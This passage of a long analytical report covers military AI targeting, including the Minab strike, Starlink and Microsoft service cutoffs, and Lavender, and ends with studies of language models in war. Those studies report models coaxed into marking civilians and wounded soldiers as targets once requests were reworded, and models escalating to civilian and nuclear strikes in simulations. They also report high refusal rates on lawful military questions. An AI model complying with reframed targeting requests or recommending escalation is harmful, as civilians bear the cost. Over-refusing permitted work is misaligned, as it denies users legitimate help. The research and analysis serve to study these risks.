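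Software can still make such errors more frequent. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI copying existing practice can speed up that kind of error. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, raised Maven's weak object-recognition scores in the debate over Minab, but better image recognition would not have corrected the database's wrong description of the targeted building.

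Computer vision played a more direct part in the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, uses the case to argue that no evidence supports claims that Maven reduced civilian harm. However, a rise in deaths after Maven's arrival does not establish that Maven caused it. In Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside.

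### How long a reviewer could have had

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the first day's targets. In the exercises described earlier, about twenty people using Maven matched the targeting work of a much larger staff. The rough figures below assume that one such team handled all 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, and did nothing else.

| Assumption | Calculation | Minutes per target |
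|---|---|---|
| All twenty work for 24 hours without a break | 20 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 | 28.8 |
| Ten work at a time, in two 12-hour shifts | 10 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 | 14.4 |
| Two of the ten on shift are lawyers, and one lawyer checks each target | 2 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 | 2.9 |
| One officer at a time approves every target | 1 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000 | 1.4 |

Giving every target three separate half-hour checks would take 1,500 hours of work, or 125 people on 12-hour shifts. The pace fell after the first day. At 13,000 targets in a month, or about 430 a day, ten people on shift would have had about 33 minutes per target.

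The real operation surely involved more than one team, and the school's place on the first day's list did not depend on a decision made that morning. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists" of verified targets. If checking one record against recent images takes an analyst two hours, fifty analysts could recheck 1,000 records in a 40-hour week. That would be a considerable but feasible effort in the run-up to a war, so "expediency" is a weak excuse if CNN's sources are right.

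The shortage of time matters more for targets that appear once a war has begun. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also thinks leaders mistook a high rate of strikes for progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting. Under civilian control, elected leaders judge whether hitting targets serves the war's purpose, and software that finds more targets cannot settle that question.

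### Experiments on automation bias

More review time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, tested whether people do so in simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one image without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, the level expected by chance. Participants trusted a more human-looking robot only slightly more, and giving the robot a physical body made no difference.

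Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an earlier and larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make officers trust it more without improving their judgment.

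Neither experiment recreates a military headquarters. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Officers who use a system every day may learn where it fails, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had such experience and still trusted their computers.

Minab does not fit the usual description of automation bias well. In CNN's account, the software warned users that the information was old, but people trusted the target list and overrode the warning. If that is what happened, training officers to be more sceptical of computers would not have been enough. Commanders would also have needed a rule that kept unchecked records off the list, such as the expiry dates Kamien proposed.

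### Who could have asked questions

Several people outside the targeting staff had the job of catching such errors. What they could see depended partly on who owned each part of Maven. The government probably owns the data and Palantir most of the program.

| Who | What they could see | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and their staffs | Records, maps and alerts, but probably not Palantir's full method of ranking | Pressure to supply targets for the opening of the war |
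| Military lawyers | The target file that the staff gave them | An outdated file could look lawful |
| Civilian-harm specialists | No-strike lists and past incidents, and the software only where a command gave them access | Fewer staff and outdated lists |
| Weapons testers | Trial results, and the program's inner workings only as far as the contract allowed | Fewer staff |
| Congressional committees | Budgets, briefings and whatever reports the Pentagon sent | The Pentagon's refusal to release its findings |

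Commanders or the civilian-harm office could have asked when someone had last checked the building, without access to Palantir's code. Congress had ordered the office's creation in 2022, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had "dramatically scaled back" its work. One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That is an opinion, and the no-strike list was already out of date when Bryant worked there, but the cuts removed people who were trying to fix it.

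The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions and reports to legislators and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and said this would remove duplicated work and save $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but they also want to acquire the systems they test.

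*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that such testing matters more for AI than for older weapons, because a model can fail without warning in conditions its training did not cover. It recommends extra scrutiny for any system that relies on machine learning to advise on lethal force, even when a person makes the final decision. Maven appears to qualify. Testing the software alone, however, might have missed the problem at Minab. Testers would also have had to put an outdated record into the system and watch what the officers did with it.

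### The inquiry

Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the available intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had "locked down" interviews that could have helped officers still choosing targets. A US official replied that an independent investigation under a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage.

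CNN's sources suspected that officials had another motive, to avoid an embarrassing assessment like the one in 2025. That year, the agency found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, contrary to President Trump's claim, and its director later lost his job. If the sources were right, officials weakened civilian control while formally exercising it, because Congress and the public could no longer learn what the armed forces had done.

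The investigating general submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearly over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Trump said in June that he had not read the report and added, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone could reach a firm conclusion. The official who defended the delay told CNN that the failures went back years and required further examination. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and give details.

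About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covers the demands made on 13 July. Kaine sent Hegseth his questions about the target lists on 24 July. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also wanted answers. He said that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

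In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings on the school strike until after the midterm elections. The Republicans lost ground on 3 November, and even Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. Americans voted on the conduct of the war without an official account of its deadliest reported strike, and the Pentagon still had not released one as of 26 November.

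## Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel: suppliers that restrict or stop a service

Suppliers can also affect a war by limiting or stopping a service that an army already uses. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, cut off Starlink service to Ukrainian troops during an offensive in 2022, according to people who knew of the order. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025.

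### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

Ukrainian soldiers connect to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, through small dishes and use it to talk to commanders, send drone video and aim artillery. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister, asked Elon Musk for help on Twitter. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was on. SpaceX had already been discussing the service with the US government, according to Reuters (2025), which interviewed more than three dozen people who knew the company's operations and technology.

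By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals. SpaceX provided the first batch, and Poland says it bought about half the total and pays to keep those connected. Ukraine's army came to rely on a network that others largely paid for. No published agreement from 2022 obliged SpaceX to cover a particular area.

### Sevastopol and Kherson, 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine was preparing to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that relied on Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to extend it. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson then corrected his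 account in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, writing that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea and that Musk did not enable it when they asked. CNN and the Washington Post also corrected their reports (Snopes, 2023).

The evidence for a real shutdown comes from Kherson, the southern region that Ukraine was retaking at about the same time. Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized. One said he gave the order on 30 September. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets, and a Ukrainian military official said the encirclement of a Russian position at Beryslav "stalled entirely". Ukraine later took the town.

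SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error, and Musk did not comment. The report's three sources are anonymous, but soldiers and a drone specialist who were in the region independently described losing the connection. They disagreed about whether the outage lasted several hours or several days.

The sources thought that Musk feared nuclear retaliation by Russia. On 21 September, President Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Musk had spent weeks talking privately to Biden administration officials, some of whom shared his fear. Reuters found no sign that any of them ordered the shutdown. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic but got little explanation.

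A soldier who loses the Starlink connection cannot tell whether SpaceX cut it off, Russia jammed it, or a technical fault caused the outage. In July 2025 a software problem at SpaceX took Starlink down along the whole front for about two and a half hours. The public did not learn of the Kherson order for almost three years, so in Feaver's terms the chance of detection was low. Ukraine also had few ways to punish the company. Musk wrote of Starlink in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off."

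### The Pentagon contract and the 2026 speed limit

In mid-2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay SpaceX for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. The Pentagon did not disclose the terms, but the research firm Quilty Space estimates the deal's value at $537 million. Since then Ukraine has depended on a service bought at least in part by another government.

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drone units' terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military service, lost their connection above a certain speed, and the units cancelled some missions. President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed SpaceX "and of course" the United States, while Musk said such limits were "decided by the US military and ultimately" by the president. America 2.0's *Starlink in Ukraine* (2026), a web page that tracks the competing claims, noted the next day that the Pentagon and White House had not commented and that no document showed who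 had ordered the limit. Ukrainians were suspicious of the timing because President Trump had just struck a diesel deal with Moscow and called for Zelensky's replacement.

Musk's account became more plausible ten days later, when The Straits Times' *US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine* (2026) cited sources saying that both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked SpaceX to switch Starlink on or off in several countries, including Ukraine, Iran, Yemen and Lebanon. This report does not prove that Washington ordered the October limit.

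Ukraine learned of each restriction only when its forces ran into it.

| Episode | Who decided | On what authority | When Kyiv learned | When Washington learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol, September 2022 | Musk | SpaceX's ownership of the network | When it asked for coverage and he refused | Apparently at the time, since Musk was consulting US officials |
| Kherson, about 30 September 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters' sources | SpaceX's ownership of the network | When terminals went dark, with no explanation | From Ukrainian calls during the outage, if not earlier |
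| Starshield speed limit, October 2026 | The US military and president, according to Musk; SpaceX and the United States, according to Zelensky | US government ownership and control of Starshield, if Musk is right | When drones lost their connection | Beforehand, if Musk is right |

If Musk is right about October, American civilian control worked in one sense, because an elected president limited a service that his own government controls. It also meant that a foreign president decided how fast Ukraine's drones could move while staying connected. Informal requests to a company are harder for Congress to examine than written orders.

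Schneid (2026) asked in *Ukraine’s Satellite Disruption Exposes a Central Risk of Modern Warfare* whom armies can trust to keep such technology running. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that by December Ukraine had found workarounds and its NATO partners wanted their own systems.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to America's National Security Agency, intercepts communications. In 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and work began on moving intelligence material into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. From 2022 the unit reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there, because it lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls. The Guardian revealed the project on 6 August 2025 with the Israeli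 outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian article that also appeared in the Irish Examiner, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre.

After an earlier review of its Israeli business, Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supported.

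After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. The reviewers read the company's financial records, internal documents and messages but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the article, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy promises. A supplier that promises not to look at its customers' data will find it hard to enforce limits on how they use that data unless outsiders, such as the journalists in this case, report possible violations.

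Microsoft made the decision itself under its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It told Israeli officials late in the week before the announcement. It disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft has not publicly named the unit or listed every service it stopped, and it still sells the ministry other software and cloud services.

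By then the unit had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. It appears to have done so in early August, within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told local newspapers that the unit had backed up its data and that the military had lost no operational capability. There is no evidence that the surveillance stopped when Microsoft ended its part in it.

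The head of Microsoft's Israeli branch left in May 2026, after headquarters investigated whether the branch had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Their contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year, probably on a smaller scale.

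### A contract that forbids withdrawal

Israel had prepared for this risk with other suppliers. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for government cloud services. According to a +972 investigation of leaked finance ministry documents, republished by The Wire, the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their own terms. If they do, they face legal action and heavy penalties. Israel must still obey its own law, respect copyright and not resell the technology.

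The contract also requires a company to alert Israel if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone. The company does this by sending Israel a payment based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law. Neither company said whether it had ever used the code.

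Nimbus gives the Israeli government the security of supply that Ukraine lacked, but it also prevents the supplier from acting as a check. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had used Amazon's face recognition to monitor Palestinians and had told the company about it, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026).

### Lavender and Gospel

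The Israeli military built its two best-known targeting tools itself, so no supplier could withdraw them. Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A score rises if someone is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changes address or phone number, or appears in Hamas files, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post. The software marks anyone who scores above a threshold as a target. Lowering the threshold produces more targets and more mistakes, so whoever sets it makes a decision about whom the army may kill.

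Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the Gaza war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Officers used another program, "Where's Daddy?", to learn when a marked man had entered his family's home, and then bombed the home.

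If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per person, it would have taken 18,500 hours. These figures show the scale of the allegation but don't measure wrongful strikes, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

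The military denies most of this. In a statement that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" and said it used no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one. A longer explanation by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026) describes three human steps: an analyst examines the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

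Written rules and wartime practice often differ, which could explain some of the conflict between these accounts, but not all of it, because Abraham's sources say that the army itself waived the checks. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) judged that the tools relied on faulty data, but could not document when or where the military had used them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the systems.

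State ownership did let the army inspect its own tools, which the Pentagon often cannot do with tools from its contractors. An internal audit found that software searching intercepted calls could not tell whether "watermelon" meant the fruit or was a code word for a bomb. But if the officers Abraham cites are right, commanders who had full control of Lavender used that control to reduce checks. A government that owns its software can impose limits without negotiating with a company, but only if its leaders want those limits.

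### Preventing abuse or overruling a government

In both cases, unelected executives stopped a service that an elected government's forces were using. People can easily approve of Microsoft's decision and object to Musk's in 2022, but a general right to make such decisions would let suppliers withdraw service from a counteroffensive as well as from mass surveillance.

The argument for companies having this power is that other checks are weak. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, notes that courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security. He also thinks Unit 8200 had strong incentives to collect ever more data after it failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A technology company may then be the only outsider able to refuse. But Berger doubts that companies are well placed to judge. He asks whether Microsoft,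 if it objects to surveillance on Azure, should also worry about a spy agency's use of Word or Windows.

Critics of suppliers' power to restrict or stop a service point to who bears the consequences. Musk's fear of nuclear war was reasonable, but Ukrainians would have suffered first from either a Russian nuclear strike or a failed offensive, and their president is accountable to them for how he weighs those risks. Former American defence leaders say elected officials have a "right to be wrong", which would cover that choice. Companies also respond to pressure from people other than voters. Microsoft acted amid protests by employees and demands from investors. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes this pressure as a planned and well-funded campaign.

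This objection is weaker for Unit 8200 than for Ukraine, because the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections.

Companies can reply that any firm may refuse business. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote, and like every company it decides what to offer. Google relied on the same freedom when it left Project Maven. Many who accept this still distinguish refusing a contract from withdrawing a service in battle, because a unit under fire cannot look for another supplier as a government can when a company turns it down at the start.

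The distinction is useful but doesn't fit every case. Microsoft withdrew mid-contract, yet the unit apparently had a backup and another supplier. At Sevastopol, Musk only declined to extend the service, but Ukraine had planned an attack around coverage it thought it had. The harm depends largely on whether the customer has warning and an alternative.

If suppliers could object only when signing a contract, they would also need to know in advance what the customer will do. Microsoft says it discovered the surveillance only after a newspaper wrote about it, four years after Nadella met Sariel. Without the ability to withdraw, it would have had to keep providing the service.

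The two decisions differ more clearly in procedure. Microsoft relied on published terms, told Israeli officials before the public and gave its reasons openly. Musk did none of these things, according to Reuters's account of the Kherson order. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, did not say publicly until February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes". Fair procedure gives a government time to adapt and lets the public judge the reasons, though it does not make a company accountable to voters.

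Governments can also make withdrawal less damaging. In 2025 Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then backed down. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, now wants contracts to guarantee service. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, prefers duplicate systems in wartime, though they cost more. But in mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, and its closest rival, OneWeb, had about 650. Running software on an army's own machines may also help, although the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came to include whether the company could switch off a model that the Pentagon was already using.

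Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say when a company wants to cut off a security agency, so that an executive would not decide alone. In Ukraine's case, the elected government with that say would be American, not Ukrainian. If Musk is telling the truth about the speed limit, Washington already has more influence than Berger proposes.

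## What commercial language models bring to decisions in war

SpaceX and Microsoft affected military operations by limiting or stopping a service. A company that supplies a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, can affect operations even while the service runs normally, because its training choices help determine which requests the model refuses, which targets it marks and how readily it recommends force.

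### How a supplier's choices enter a model

The supplier chooses the training data, from which the model picks up facts, habits of language and assumptions about the world. It then trains the model towards behaviour it prefers, often by having people rate sample answers. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) point out in *Testing the Limits* that ratings vary with the raters' backgrounds, so the model can acquire biases that nobody at the company intended. The supplier can also add real-time safeguards, separate software that detects, and sometimes blocks, requests the supplier considers harmful. It also writes a usage policy into the contract.

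Officials can see and change some of these layers much more easily than others. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the layers work in Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic has supplied to national security users since March 2025.

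| Layer | What officials can inspect | How they can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually only the effects on the model's answers | Choose another model or pay for further training |
| Training towards preferred behaviour | The effects, by testing the model before use | Ask the supplier for a specialised version |
| Real-time safeguards | Whether the software blocks requests | Have the supplier limit or remove them |
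| Usage policy | The full text | Negotiate the contract |

Claude Gov keeps a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but the safeguard cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but kept two restrictions that the department later disputed. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those restrictions. Public argument has focused on the usage policy, where the parties can cite a clause. Training affects far more of the model's answers, but no contract lists its effects.

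Officials therefore have to find those effects by testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, without supervision from Anthropic. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. They can find only the effects they think to ask about. A deployed model does not change on its own, so the results hold until Anthropic trains a replacement, which the testers then have to evaluate from the start.

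A model built for one kind of customer may not suit another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The staff's questions about diseases probably resembled ones that a company would not want to answer for the general public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's needs. The court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the changes.

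These limits came with the product. No official had decided that the CDC should work under them, and removing them required the supplier's help. The agency at least noticed the problem, because a refusal is visible. A vague or incomplete answer might not have prompted anyone to complain.

### How often models refuse military requests

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 31 public models refused or evaded 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, which soldiers commonly ask and a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models. The table gives a selection of results, in per cent.

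| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded the question | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so refusal rates for everyday military work would be much lower. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general models serve soldiers badly. But neither point explains why refusal rates differ so widely between suppliers.

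Almost a quarter of the questions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet left unanswered got blank replies, which probably come from real-time safeguards that a supplier could switch off for a military customer. Most of the remaining refusals appear to come from training and are harder to remove. EdgeRunner adapted one of OpenAI's downloadable models for military work, and the adapted version answered 3 per cent of the questions, the same share as the original. A government that retrains a commercial model on its own material may therefore keep the supplier's refusals without intending to.

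Models have done better at refusing plainly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 per cent.

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) asked newer models to mark targets in drone and satellite images, a narrow job within a larger weapons system. Refusals were uncommon, and no real-time safeguard blocked a request. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models complied immediately. Most refusals gave way when the testers described the task differently. In the drone images, models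 often marked civilians, ambulances and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

Many models also marked the school in Minab on real satellite images of the area. This gives little reason to think that a language model would have caught the outdated record behind the February strike. But Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a deployed weapon or in real American targeting work, and most of its drone scenes used generated images.

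Suppliers' models differed here too. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 6 per cent. Anthropic had insisted on a contractual limit on autonomous weapons, yet its commercial models marked targets far more often than OpenAI's, so at least in this comparison, a company's public position on war was a poor guide to its models' behaviour.

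The three tests used different models, so comparisons are rough. But the results suggest that models react more to how a request sounds than to its likely consequences. Models refused open requests for war crimes, refused many lawful questions that mentioned violence, and complied with a plain instruction to mark targets in scenes that included civilians.

### Legal risk and civilian harm in simulated wars

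Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets models select when they command a country's forces. He ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played all six unnamed countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. To look for regional bias, he set a third of the runs in the South China Sea, a third in Eastern Europe and a third in the Middle East, and changed nothing else.

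He measured legal risk by counting strikes on purely civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, and on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which can be lawful. He measured moral harm by assigning each kind of civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a residential city as 221. A model that struck one bridge, one station and one camp would average (5 + 30 + 86) ÷ 3, or about 40 casualties per strike.

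| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries each taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were only about 1.4 per cent of the total. But a commander who reads many recommendations in a long campaign would eventually see one to strike civilians, and the expected harm rose as the conflicts went on.

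The data show a reliable difference between Llama and Gemini in civilian strikes, but not between GPT-4o and Gemini. Region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, though Gemini and Llama chose fewer dual-use targets in the South China Sea than in Eastern Europe.

Half the actions available in Drinkall's simulation were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and he had no human players for comparison, so his figures are better for ranking models than for predicting deaths. He concludes from the ranking that an official who selects a model also selects a level of legal and moral risk. Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, has adapted a Llama model from Meta for military use, and that version may behave better or worse than the original.

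### Escalation and nuclear use

Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up with twelve newer models, in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

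In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, and found that nuclear use was common. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Each model played 14 of the 42 sides. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, when playing 12 of its 14 sides, Gemini 11 and GPT-5.2 9. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, because random accidents built into the game made its actions more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

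GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked models simpler questions many more times. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of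 these answers recommended threats. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and each of the other models did so in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from measuring nuclear use per game instead of per decision. A model that used a nuclear weapon in 2 per cent of its decisions would have a 28 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of using one at least once in a 16-turn game, which is about Payne's average length. The models in his games reached 64 to 86 per cent, so the design of the games probably accounts for much of the rest. Each model faced a rival that fought back, and the games produced a winner.

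League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, at first could not reproduce the escalation. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute and set their own aims. The countries avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

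The dispute over what causes escalation matters for civilian control. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training data, which contains plenty of writing on coercion and deterrence but little on de-escalation. If they are right, the supplier's model brings its own view of nuclear strategy to the officials who use it. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives of the game drive escalation, in which case much depends on the officials who write the model's instructions. Officials can review instructions far more easily than a training set. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe their own moves, while Payne supplied a menu, and they do not know which change mattered.

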